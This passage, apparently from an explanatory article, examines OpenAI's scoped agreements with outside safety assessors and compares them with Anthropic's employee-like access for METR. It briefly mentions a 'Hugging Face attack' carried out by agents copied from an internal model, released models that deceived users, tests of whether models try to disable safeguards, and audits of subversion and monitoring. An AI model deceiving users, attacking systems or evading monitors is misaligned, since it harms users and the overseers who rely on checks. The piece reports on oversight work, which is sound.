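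Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But Goodfire might still become OpenAI's subsidiary, so its relationship with OpenAI differs from that of a nonprofit such as METR.

Transluce has the least time, six weeks. It will examine OpenAI's tests of alignment after the main stage of training, and may use some of its own tools and tests on the models OpenAI provides. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Six weeks is enough to find gaps in a set of tests, but probably not to build better ones and show that they work.

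### Results that Transluce cannot publish

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models will apply to at least one model that Transluce examines. The ban protects OpenAI's commercial secrets, but it covers general conclusions as well as the technical details behind them.

Suppose Transluce collects 100 transcripts in which a released model deceived its user and another 100 from an internal-only model. OpenAI's test catches 90 of the first group and 40 of the second. Transluce could publish the 90, and readers would reasonably think the test was good. It could not publish the 40, although that result matters more for judging the risks inside the company. (These figures are invented.)

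The board committee would see both numbers in the unredacted findings. If Transluce told the public that the restrictions had affected its conclusions, readers might guess that the hidden result was worse than the published one, because Transluce would have less reason to warn them if the two results matched. But they would not know whether the test had missed 20 cases or 60, or which model had produced them.

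Nearly all the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an internal research model, so if the investigators had worked under Transluce's terms, they could not have published most of what they found, even with every technical detail removed. The published terms don't specify what happens if OpenAI later releases a model that was internal-only when tested.

### What employees tell Apollo Research

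Apollo's staff may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reported. Apollo cannot publish information from any employee discussion unless OpenAI formally attests that the information is true or Apollo can establish it independently.

An engineer might tell Apollo that the team switched off a monitor for two days during training because it was slowing the work down. Apollo could look for a two-day gap in the monitoring records and publish any it found. But the records might not show why the gap occurred, so Apollo would probably need an attestation from OpenAI to publish the engineer's explanation. OpenAI could decline to give one, perhaps because it disagreed with the engineer or because the admission would be embarrassing.

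There is a good argument for some rule of this kind, since an employee may repeat a rumour, misunderstand another team's work or accidentally reveal a trade secret. Reporters and auditors also look for a second source before they rely on what one person says. Unusually, the company under examination here can supply or withhold the confirmation. The terms Mowshowitz quotes leave open whether a second employee's account would count as independent proof.

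The rule will do the least harm on questions that technical records can help answer, such as whether a model tried to disable a safeguard. It will do more harm where the evidence is mostly what people remember. For example, several researchers might tell Apollo that they felt pressured to explain away a worrying result. No log would prove it, and OpenAI would have little reason to attest to it.

### The right to describe the gaps

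If OpenAI declines an attestation, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits the conclusions, and it can do the same for the effect of redactions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo calls the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

This is an improvement on the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, in which the terms of the agreement were confidential. Apollo can tell readers which questions it could not assess. Transluce will use the AEF-1 standard to document its conditions and will list the access requests that OpenAI declined.

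Such disclosures give OpenAI a reason to grant requests. If it refuses ten, the public will hear about ten refusals, which may look worse than whatever the documents contained. But this pressure works only if OpenAI minds the criticism. An assessor can report that OpenAI refused an attestation without being able to report what the employee said, so readers learn how incomplete the evidence is but not what to conclude from it.

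OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication for what it calls responsible disclosure periods, in line with the principles it published in September. A finding about a model in training may be much less useful if it appears after OpenAI has released that model. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. In other professions, cooling-off periods usually restrict people from moving straight between an assessor and the organisation it assesses.

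### How far this is from employee-like access

Critics soon compared the agreements with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx argued that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots and noted that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

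Slack messages could show assessors when employees first noticed a problem and whether anyone acted on the warning. The summer investigators could not examine OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack at all, and they would have needed these messages to do so. Slack presumably also contains legal advice, personal matters and plans for unrelated products, so OpenAI has grounds for refusing unlimited access, but it could offer searches of the relevant channels.

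Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak had been the technical contact for outside investigators and knew what the work required, but OpenAI had dismissed Korbak only weeks before. Mowshowitz, who had no such dispute with OpenAI, was pleased with the choice of assessors and reached the same conclusion about the promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible, and did not mention Altman's September 12 promise.

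Transluce, one of OpenAI's own assessors, has addressed whether OpenAI kept that promise, writing that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. In September, Apollo Research argued against relying on final checkpoints and said that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it accepted a pilot with scoped access, which it described as a step towards embedded evaluations.

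OpenAI defended these arrangements as an early step. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the sensitive tools and models that mattered most for assessing key safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships over time. The company also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list, and that it had a process for turning informal remarks into official statements.

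OpenAI's actions so far lend some support to this. The Hugging Face inquiry grew from two days to six, and its evidence from about 80 transcripts to about 1,300. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. A new programme with four organisations and very sensitive material could sensibly start with limited permissions and relax them as people learn what causes problems.

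During the summer exercise on OpenAI's monitoring, Rein and Kaufman had access to the company's internal codebase and documentation and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. The exercise lasted three weeks and produced a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff. OpenAI had already shown, then, that it could give outsiders wide access when it was the main reader of their work. Giving the same access to assessors writing for the public would be a harder test.

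### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic had already gone further with one evaluator. *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, announced that six METR employees had employee-like access and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. These terms weaken OpenAI's argument about the lack of standards, because a direct competitor with similar secrets had set out a workable arrangement a month earlier.

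The bank comparison makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, and the bank cannot end the visit if it dislikes the findings. METR cannot order Anthropic to change, and Anthropic invited it in. Anthropic also gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so its best agreement is not typical.

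A fair comparison would therefore set one deep arrangement at Anthropic against several narrower ones at OpenAI. The main difference is scope rather than team size, since Apollo's team at OpenAI also has six people. METR's staff at Anthropic can pursue a question that nobody anticipated when the agreement was signed, while an assessor at OpenAI who found an unexpected problem outside its subject would have to ask for more access. But four organisations with different methods may notice things that one would miss, and OpenAI would find it harder to depend on a single friendly assessor.

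### Reports still due

As of early December 2026, the four assessors have only just begun work and have yet to publish their main results. Transluce's six weeks will end around mid-January 2027, after which it is due to publish a report and plans to carry out the larger assessment. Apollo will publish one report on whether training encourages subversion, and another on testing, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion. If Apollo's four months began with the November announcement, they will end in March.

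METR is due to assess the reinforcement learning run first. It has also reached a preliminary agreement with OpenAI for a second test of the company's monitoring, which could show whether the changes since July have worked. Goodfire has promised to publish what it learns during the collaboration, but OpenAI has not described a final report.
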